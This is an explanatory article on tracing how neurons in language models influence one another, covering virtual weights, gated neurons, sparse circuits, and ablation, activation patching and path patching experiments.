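# Tracing Upstream and Downstream Pathways Between Neurons in Language Models

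## What is a neuron in a language model, and how can one neuron influence another?

Pathway tracing is a way to explain a language model's output by following activity through the model's internal units, in this case neurons. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs. Even a small language model has more than a hundred thousand neurons.

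Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A neuron in an early layer becomes strongly active at the word "Dallas", and the model then outputs "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced this question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found neurons in between that respond to Texas and others that respond to state capitals. Explaining how the first neuron contributed to the answer requires knowing which later neurons it affected and by what route.

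### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit for "Austin" makes "Austin" more probable as the next token.

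Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a layer of a transformer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Each token position has its own stream. For layer i,

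stream after layer i = stream before layer i + attention output + MLP output

The two outputs come from the two parts of a layer. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It then extracts some content from each of those positions, takes the weighted average, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information about "Dallas" to the end of the question.

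### What one neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Its output, the activation, is a single number, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define as the value after the nonlinearity. In most recent models the neuron is gated, and its activation h is

h = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the stream at that position after a rescaling step, and "gate" and "up" are the neuron's read vectors, two weight vectors fixed by training. Reading the stream means taking the dot product of x with a read vector, which is large when the two point in roughly the same direction. SiLU(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

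The neuron then adds h × w to the stream, where w is a third fixed vector, called its write vector. The context determines the size and sign of h but does not change w.

For example, if gate · x is 3 and up · x is 2, then h is about 5.7. If up · x is −2 instead, h is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts its write vector. If gate · x is −5, SiLU returns about −0.03, and the neuron does almost nothing whatever the value of up · x. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes an imagined neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, and whose other read vector and write vector both represent the word "review". This neuron strengthens "review" as a prediction, but only where a verb fits.

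Negative activations matter but are easy to overlook. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Neuron 2760 of layer 28 promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its write vector.

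A neuron consists only of these vectors, so a person can write one by hand. *Kolpona* (2026), a paper on getting language models to produce chip designs, describes how to do this with three vectors. One determines where the neuron is active, another determines what it measures there, and the third determines which tokens it makes more likely. In one model from that paper, each vector has 2,560 numbers, for a total of 7,680. Older models use a simpler neuron with a single read vector and no gate, so h is a nonlinear function of one dot product.

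### The routes from one neuron to another

If neuron A's output can affect neuron B, then A is upstream of B and B is downstream of A. The architecture rules out most pairs. Neurons in the same layer cannot affect each other during a single pass over the text because they compute their activations in parallel, and information does not flow from later tokens to earlier ones. The "Dallas" neuron can therefore affect only neurons in later layers, at "Dallas" or any token after it.

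The simplest way one neuron can influence another is directly through the stream. The upstream neuron adds h × w to the stream, where it stays, and a later neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own read vector. Ignoring the rescaling step for now, the upstream neuron contributes h × (w · read vector) to that dot product. If h is 4 and w · read vector is 0.5, it contributes 2. Elhage and colleagues call such products of weights virtual weights because they link layers that no actual weight matrix joins, including layers far apart.

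One neuron can also influence another through neurons in between. The upstream neuron activates a middle neuron, which adds its own vector to the residual stream. This vector need not resemble the one that activated the middle neuron, so activity about Dallas can lead to activity about Texas. A middle neuron can also cancel what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compared the read and write vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to add more of the direction they respond to, while those in later layers tend to remove it. An upstream neuron's contribution may therefore be gone from the stream well before the last layer.

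To reach another token position, the influence has to pass through an attention head, which it can do in two ways. One is through the content that the head carries. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the small model pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Neurons at "keys" register the plural, a head carries it to "cabinet", and neurons there raise the score of "are". Eighteen neurons and one head account for most of the effect. To show that a neuron's influence went through a given head, they changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect, then repeated the change while holding fixed what the head carried over from that position. The part of the effect that disappeared the second time had travelled through the head.

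The other way is to change where the head attends. A head computes its weights from the streams too, by matching a "query" vector at the current position against a "key" vector at each candidate position. Anything upstream that alters a query or a key alters the weights. The best-known case, from Elhage and colleagues, involves two heads. The first marks each position with the token that came just before it. When "Mr" appears again late in a text, the second attends to the earlier position marked "Mr", which holds "Smith", and copies "Smith". The first head affects only where the second attends, not the content it copies. The models in that study had no MLPs, but a neuron adds to the same stream and can shift a later head's weights in the same way. Since the weights sum to 1, more attention to one token means less to the others, so a neuron can also affect a later one by drawing attention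 away from information it did not contribute.

The last route is normalisation. Before a layer reads the stream, most recent models divide the whole vector by its root mean square. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (1, 1), so its root mean square is 1, and a downstream neuron reads only the first number. If an upstream neuron adds 6 to the second number, the stream becomes (1, 7) and its root mean square rises to 5. The downstream neuron's reading then falls from 1 to 0.2, even though the upstream neuron added nothing to the first number. In a stream of thousands of numbers, a single neuron would have to write an enormous vector to have this large an effect, which is probably why many analyses treat the divisor as a constant. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations.

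### How many pathways there are

These routes combine, so the number of possible pathways multiplies with every layer. Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each. At each of the 14 layers between a neuron in the first layer and one in the last, a pathway can either skip the layer or pass through one of its neurons. That makes 8,193 options per layer, and 8,193 to the power of 14 is about 6 × 10^54 pathways between that one pair of neurons. Attention heads add more pathways, which this count leaves out. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of chains of two heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of chains of three with the cube.

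Restricting the search to individual connections helps, but it still leaves many candidates. When Arora and colleagues kept only the thousand neurons that seemed most important for a task, each example still had up to 500,000 possible connections. The 18 neurons in pythia-1b suggest that most of these connections have very little influence, at least on a simple task, but it is hard to find the few that have more.

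### Direct, indirect and total effect

One neuron can influence another through several routes at once, so "the effect of one neuron on another" can mean more than one thing. A three-neuron network is enough to show this. The network uses ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A = 2

B = ReLU(A − 1) = 1

T = ReLU(A + 3B − 1) = 4

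T is the target. A feeds T on its own account and also through B.

The total effect of A on T is how much T changes when we change A and let everything downstream respond. Setting A to 0 makes B equal to ReLU(−1) = 0, so T also becomes ReLU(−1) = 0. T falls from 4 to 0, so the total effect is 4.

The direct effect is the change in T when A changes but the neurons in between keep their original values. With A at 0 and B still at 1, T falls from 4 to ReLU(0 + 3 − 1) = 2, so the direct effect is 2. For the indirect effect, T still receives A = 2, but B takes the value it would have if A were 0. T then falls from 4 to ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, so the indirect effect is 3.

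| What changes | A as B receives it | A as T receives it | B | T | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – |
| A set to 0 everywhere (total) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A set to 0 for T only (direct) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A set to 0 for B only (indirect) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 5, but the total effect is 4 because removing both contributions makes T's input −1, and ReLU returns 0 where a linear unit would return −1. Subtracting the direct effect from the total therefore gives an indirect effect of 2, while measuring the indirect effect by itself gives 3, and both methods are valid. The effects also depend on the replacement value. If A is set to 1 instead of 0, the total effect is still 4, but the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 3, which do add up to the total.

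In a real model, "direct" is slightly misleading, because attention heads may still carry the influence from one position to another. It means that the other neurons stay fixed. Arora and colleagues compute both the total and the direct effect for pairs of neurons. For the total effect, they let influence flow through the MLP layers in between, and for the direct effect, they block it there. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisor in both calculations, so neither effect includes influence that passes through changes in those values.

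### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons can't be described by a single label like "the Dallas neuron." A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a standard example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. Overlapping directions interfere with one another. For example, if three directions are spread evenly around a flat plane, 120 degrees apart, a signal of 1 along any of them produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the others. The same idea can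 apply to the residual stream, where the pressure to share dimensions is severe. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons come before the stream as it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, and researchers dispute whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons.

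## Can the connections between neurons be read from the weights?

A model's weights don't change between prompts, so if researchers could read the connections between neurons from the weights, their description would hold for every prompt. This approach first worked in image models, where explicit weights join each layer to the next.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons and applies a ReLU. The network computes the same neuron at every place in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position.

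Some of these neurons detect curves in a particular orientation. Their main inputs are cruder curve and line detectors one layer earlier. When an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid between them lie along an arc. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the early detector responds to a piece of curve at each point along that arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron through negative weights.

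Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, checked this reading by building curve detectors with weights set by hand to follow the algorithm they had read from the network. The hand-built neurons responded approximately like the trained ones across a range of curve radii and orientations. The reading was still incomplete, because Olah and colleagues did not understand the many smaller weights feeding the curve detectors, and they calculated the grids they displayed by multiplying two weight matrices and ignoring the ReLU between them.

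### The car circuit

Deeper in InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its strong connections to the next layer lead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and the car neuron became the standard example. They argued that this saves the network neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

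If neurons with several meanings are common, weights are much harder to read. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original project of tracing circuits neuron by neuron.

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the circuit's discoverers, rejected the original interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Spreading the car feature across dog neurons is only useful if some later neuron has weights that recover it from their combination, and Cammarata argues that none does. Cammarata now sees the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no second published circuit with the right shape.

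The objection removes the best-known example of superposition from the weights of a real network. Superposition may still occur elsewhere, since the argument from the crowded residual stream doesn't depend on the car circuit. Cammarata's wider claim, that most neurons in modern models have one main function, needs separate evidence.

### Virtual weights between neurons

No single weight in a transformer joins two MLP neurons, but the virtual weight described earlier, the dot product of the upstream neuron's write vector and the downstream neuron's read vector, is a similar measure of their connection. It depends only on the trained weights. It doesn't show whether a neuron's output still means the same thing many layers later. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

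A gated neuron has two read vectors, so two virtual weights link it to each upstream neuron. Leaving normalisation aside for now, take an upstream neuron A and a gated neuron B at the same position, in a stream with three dimensions:

- A's write vector is (1, 0, 1).
- B's gate vector is (2, 1, 0), so the gate virtual weight is 2.
- B's up vector is (0, 1, −1), so the up virtual weight is −1.

When A has activation 1, it adds 2 to B's gate reading and subtracts 1 from its up reading. What this does to B depends on the rest of the stream:

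| Gate and up readings without A | B's activation without A | Gate and up readings with A | B's activation with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2.2 | 3 and 2 | 5.7 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 and −0.5 | −1.4 |
| −8 and 3 | −0.01 | −6 and 2 | −0.03 |

A more than doubles B's activation in the first row and turns it negative in the second. In the third row, B's gate is closed and A makes almost no difference. The two virtual weights describe A's influence on B's inputs, but they are the same in all three rows, so they cannot by themselves determine the sign or size of A's effect on B's output.

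### Attention heads and normalisation

If B is at a later token, A's contribution has to pass through an attention head. The head multiplies what it reads by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O, as Elhage and colleagues set out. The virtual weight through the head from A's write vector w to one of B's read vectors r is therefore r · (O V w), which the head scales by its attention weight on A's position. Suppose O V turns A's write vector into (0, 1, 0). The gate and up virtual weights are then both 1, and if the attention weight is 0.3, A adds 0.3 to each reading. The same neuron that lowers B's up reading at its own position raises it at a later one. V and O are fixed, but the attention weight can only be found by running the model on a prompt.

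An upstream neuron, A, can also affect a downstream neuron, B, by changing where the head attends. If A helps form the key and another neuron, C, helps form the query, their joint contribution to the attention score is the product of their activations and a fixed number. That number is specific to A, C and the head, so no single weight describes how A affects B through the attention score.

Normalisation divides the stream by a number that changes with every token, and in most models it also multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The gain is fixed, so one can merge it into the read vectors. In the example above, a gain of 0.5 on the third dimension would change the up virtual weight from −1 to −0.5. A divisor of 2 would halve A's contributions to both readings. The divisor is always positive, so it cannot reverse the sign of a contribution, and at a given token it scales all contributions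 to B equally.

### Reading the weights of real models

OpenAI researchers published lists of such connections for GPT-2 XL, an older model with ungated neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) mainly used GPT-4 to write short explanations of when each neuron activates. They also released lists of the upstream and downstream neurons with the most positive and most negative connections to each neuron. The project's documentation, available through Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, defines a connection as the upstream write vector times the gain times the downstream read vector, which is the virtual weight without the divisor.

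The explanations did not use these lists to describe a neuron's downstream effects. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, notes that the method is limited because it explains a neuron only as a function of the input text.

Gerstner and Schütze applied similar arithmetic within single neurons. They measured the cosine between a neuron's write vector and each of its own read vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of neurons have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with at least one read vector. In layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80 percent of these neurons are the same type as the imagined "review" neuron described earlier.

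In most neurons the gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles, but they can still detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two read vectors can use both to check for the concept in the direction (1, 1). It activates positively only when both readings are positive, which is a smaller region than either vector would pick out alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found it in several neurons they examined.

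They also found a neuron whose weights are misleading. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B has a write vector pointing away from "again", and its weights suggest that it removes "again" from the stream. But when "again" is a plausible next word, the gate reading is often slightly negative. SiLU then returns a small negative number, which makes the neuron's activation negative, so the neuron strengthens "again". They found this only by looking at the neuron's activations on real text.

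### Why a large weight may not matter

Pythia-1b, the small model in the "keys to the cabinet" study, has about 8 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Each pair has a virtual weight, even if the two neurons never interact. Suppose one neuron is active only in Korean text and a later one only in Python code. The virtual weight between them could be large, but the second is inactive whenever the first is active, and the first contributes nothing in Python code.

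*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It cites earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many virtual weights between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove such unused weights. It also can't adjust each virtual weight separately, because they are all products of a much smaller set of actual weights, which are connected through a residual stream with limited dimensions.

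To measure the problem directly, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It had no normalisation, which kept the arithmetic exact. Because its 1,024 neurons seemed polysemantic, they replaced them with 4,096 learned features, then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs. The study therefore concerns features more than neurons, but some of its clearest examples involve only input and output tokens, so they don't depend on how well the features were chosen.

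For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to an output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Attention gives its highest score to "ely", and the MLP gives its highest to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because "E" gets a fairly high score from every route, while each wrong candidate gets strong support from only one.

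Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error, or loss, when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight does harm. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the logits, and Var is their variance under the model's output probabilities. If a weight adds 3 to the logit of a single token with probability p, the variance is 9 × p × (1 − p). Half the variance is about 1.1 when p is 0.5, but only 0.00045 when p is 0.0001. A large weight towards an implausible token therefore scores close to zero. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

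The size of a weight was generally an unreliable guide to which connections matter, though it sometimes helped. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights usefully led to pieces of Chinese characters. Another feature is active on newlines in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but they have little net effect because position information carried by attention nearly cancels them. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens matter more. Attention activates the feature on all whitespace in code, and these weights suppress it everywhere except at newlines.

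Most virtual weights could be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range, so they could not be separated by effectiveness.

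Even so, too many weights remained to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. Allowing for statistical uncertainty lowers that figure, but it still implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but even that is more than twice as many weights as the original model has parameters. They suspect that no better score would shrink the number much, and that progress depends on finding better units than these tokens and features. Calculating helpfulness also takes a lot of computation even for this tiny model, which makes it impractical for large ones.

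### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few dimensions of the stream.

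They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

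The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks of either kind. A second neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Together, the two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so it would be feasible to inspect all of them without a particular task in mind.

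A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from these connections that the method would fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. The full model, with nothing removed, did make this mistake. Correctly predicting a new error in the full model is stronger evidence than good performance by the circuit alone.

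At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them to reach the frontier. As a possible workaround, they trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps translating between their activations, but those results are preliminary.

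In February 2026, a replication by Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but cast doubt on whether those circuits are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the full model does. Turner and colleagues cite the replication as a warning. Drori trained new models on simple stories and searched them for circuits in a similar way. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to produce "is" after a phrase about a boy and "when" after a phrase about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". A search that can find a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned may be assembling a new mechanism from the model's parts.

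Other tests supported the same conclusion. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the person's name. In a pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, yet the circuit still produced the right pronoun. In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun matching the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two had different genders. When both had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, while many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. They had apparently learned to choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's.

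These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori also replaced the removed activations with zero, where Gao and colleagues used averages. He conceded that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One researcher replied that the search should remove random or deliberately unfavourable sets of components, so that a circuit can't succeed through errors that happen to cancel. Gao and colleagues still describe their circuits as validated "with considerable rigor" in the 2026 ICML version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The bracket circuit supports that description better than most of their circuits do, since an error predicted from it appeared in the full model.

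## How do experiments measure the effect of one neuron on another?

To find out what a neuron does on a particular prompt, researchers change its activation during a run and let the rest of the model continue. If they change nothing else, any difference in a later neuron or in the output is an effect of that neuron.

The prompts "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" suit such experiments. The correct verb is "is" after the first and "are" after the second. The prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only one, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Yao and colleagues measure the model's preference with the agreement gap, G, which for this pair is the log-probability of "is" minus the log-probability of "are". In pythia-1b, the correct verb's log-probability is higher by 3.48 on average in sentences of this form, which makes it about 32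 times as probable as the wrong verb. The examples below therefore use G = +3.48 after "key" and G = −3.48 after "keys".

### Ablation

An ablation experiment runs the model twice on the same sentence. In the first run, the researcher records G without changing anything. In the second, they overwrite the neuron's activation at "key" with a replacement value, let the later layers compute as usual, and record G again. The difference in G is the neuron's total effect on the output, relative to that replacement value. To measure the neuron's total effect on another neuron, the researcher compares the other neuron's activation in the two runs.

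Imagine a plural detector whose activation is 0.2 at "key", 3 at "keys", and 1.6 on average over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. Each replacement value tests something different:

| Replacement | Change at "key" | Change at "keys" | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 to 0 | 3 to 0 | What happens if the neuron adds nothing to the stream? |
| Mean | 0.2 to 1.6 | 3 to 1.6 | What happens if the neuron responds the same way to every prompt? |
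| Resampled | 0.2 to the value from a random prompt | 3 to the value from a random prompt | What happens if the neuron responds to some unrelated prompt? |
| Patched | 0.2 to 3 | 3 to 0.2 | What happens if the neuron responds to the other sentence of the pair? |

Zero ablation barely changes this neuron in the singular sentence, so the neuron looks irrelevant there. Later neurons may still rely on its low activation as a sign that the subject is singular.

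Zero can also be an unnatural value for an activation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant input.

Mean ablation preserves that constant input and removes only what varies among the prompts in the average, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the task's own sentences, one name always appears twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the model needs to find the answer.

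Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with a value it takes on another prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this to using zeros or means, citing an argument that those push the model too far from activations it could actually have. A resampled value may still form an unusual combination with the activations around it.

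### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a chosen second prompt. The terminology is loose: Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" as other names for it. The basic experiment needs two prompts and three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, sets out. For the plural detector, the researcher would:

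1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the neuron's activation at "keys".
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record G.
3. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" again, replace the neuron's activation at "key" with the saved one, and record G.

Suppose G falls from 3.48 to 2.78 in the third run, a drop of 0.70. The difference between 3.48 and the other sentence's G of −3.48 is 6.96, so this one neuron moved the model about 10 percent of the way from "is" to "are".

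A result of zero is harder to interpret. The information may be in other neurons, or later components may have compensated for the change. The neuron may also play the same role in both sentences, and patching between a minimal pair can find only the components that respond to the difference between them. For example, a neuron that detects that the subject is a noun has about the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, but zero ablation could reveal its role.

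### The origin in causal mediation analysis

The method, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics. For example, a drug may cure a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a language model's internal components as mediators between its input and output. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the direct effect, they changed the word but kept the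 mediator at its original value. To find the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but gave the mediator the value it has after "man", a technique called activation patching.

Models are easier to study this way than patients because a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence as often as necessary, while a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

The "neurons" in this study were single entries in the vector at a token position, not hidden units of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3, while their separate effects added up to 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. But much of the gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio, because such changes multiply. If ten neurons each raise the ratio by 60 percent, their separate effects add up to 6, but together they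 multiply the ratio by about 110.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a neuron through all routes together. To isolate one route, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, in which a change may travel only along a chosen path. It involves a sender, the component they change, and a receiver, the later component whose response they want. The procedure takes four runs:

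1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Do the same on the second prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its value from the second prompt. Hold the components in between at their original values, so that they cannot pass the change on. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more and change only the receiver, to the value saved in run 3. Let everything after it respond, and record the output.

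Run 3 gives the sender's direct effect on the receiver. Run 4 shows how much that connection matters to the model's answer.

The meaning of "direct" depends on what the researcher holds fixed in run 3. Wang and colleagues were tracing attention heads, so they fixed all the other heads but let the MLPs and normalisation change. A path they call direct between two heads can therefore pass through thousands of neurons. A direct effect between two neurons, as defined earlier, excludes such paths.

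In the three-neuron network from earlier, B = ReLU(A − 1) and T = ReLU(A + 3B − 1). If A is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, path patching gives the effects already calculated, 2 along the direct path and 3 along the path through B.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For the small network, this means writing A twice:

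T = ReLU(A₁ + 3 × ReLU(A₂ − 1) − 1)

Setting A₁ to 0 changes only the direct path, and setting A₂ to 0 changes only the path through B. To test an explanation of a real model, researchers feed the original prompt to the paths they believe matter and a different prompt to all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change. They score it by

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

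Suppose the claim is that only the path through B matters. Under this test, A₁ is 0, A₂ is 2 and T is 2 instead of 4. This leaves 2 of the total effect of 4 unexplained, so the claim explains 50 percent.

Explanations that look convincing can score poorly on this test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to the two-head mechanism that completes "Mr" with "Smith" in a two-layer model without MLPs. The simplest version of the standard explanation accounted for only 28.2 percent of what the second set of heads contributed to the model's predictions. Adding more paths through heads in the first layer raised this to 48.6 percent.

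### Why the separate effects do not add up

In the small network, the direct effect and the effect through B sum to 5, while the total effect is only 4. The value of T for each combination of inputs shows why:

| | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| T receives A = 2 | 4 | 1 |
| T receives A = 0 | 2 | 0 |

Setting B to 0 lowers T by 3 when A is 2, but by only 2 when A is 0, because the ReLU stops T from going below zero. The effect of B depends on A, which statisticians call an interaction. The total effect of A is its direct effect, 2, plus the effect of B when A is 0, also 2. Adding 3 instead would overstate the total, because 3 is the effect of B when A is still 2.

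Vig and colleagues showed that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when changing the mediator has the same effect on either input. The effects approximately added up for attention heads in GPT-2, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear.

Patching one component at a time can miss interactions. T is 0 when a researcher patches A and lets B respond, and 1 when the researcher patches only B, but neither experiment includes the case where A changes and B stays at 1. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that such gaps grow quickly with the number of components. If the output is a cubic function of two components joined by a linear connection, patching them one at a time can determine 7 of the function's 10 degrees of freedom. With five components, it can determine only 16 of 56.

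To address this, Kadu and colleagues take two more measurements after changing the upstream component, one with the downstream component at its original value and one with it at the replacement value. If the difference between these two matches the downstream component's original effect, that effect still holds after the upstream change. They tried this on two kinds of attention head in the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. They call the result exploratory, and it covers a single connection between heads. Interactions between gated neurons could well be larger, since each of these neurons multiplies two readings together.

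### Crediting an attention head

The test that Yao and colleagues use to show that a neuron's influence passes through a given head, described earlier, also measures the head's share:

effect through the head = effect of the neuron − effect of the neuron with the head's input held fixed

If the neuron alone moves the model 10 percent of the way, but only 3 percent when the head's input is fixed, the head carries 7 of those 10 percentage points.

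For a neuron that comes after the head, they patch the head, then patch it again while restoring the neuron to its original activation. They attribute to the neuron whatever part of the effect disappears.

Interactions also complicate this measure. If two heads carry the same signal and either is enough, blocking one at a time removes none of the effect, so both appear to contribute nothing. Yao and colleagues therefore also blocked the two main heads together before deciding whether an upstream neuron acted through either one.

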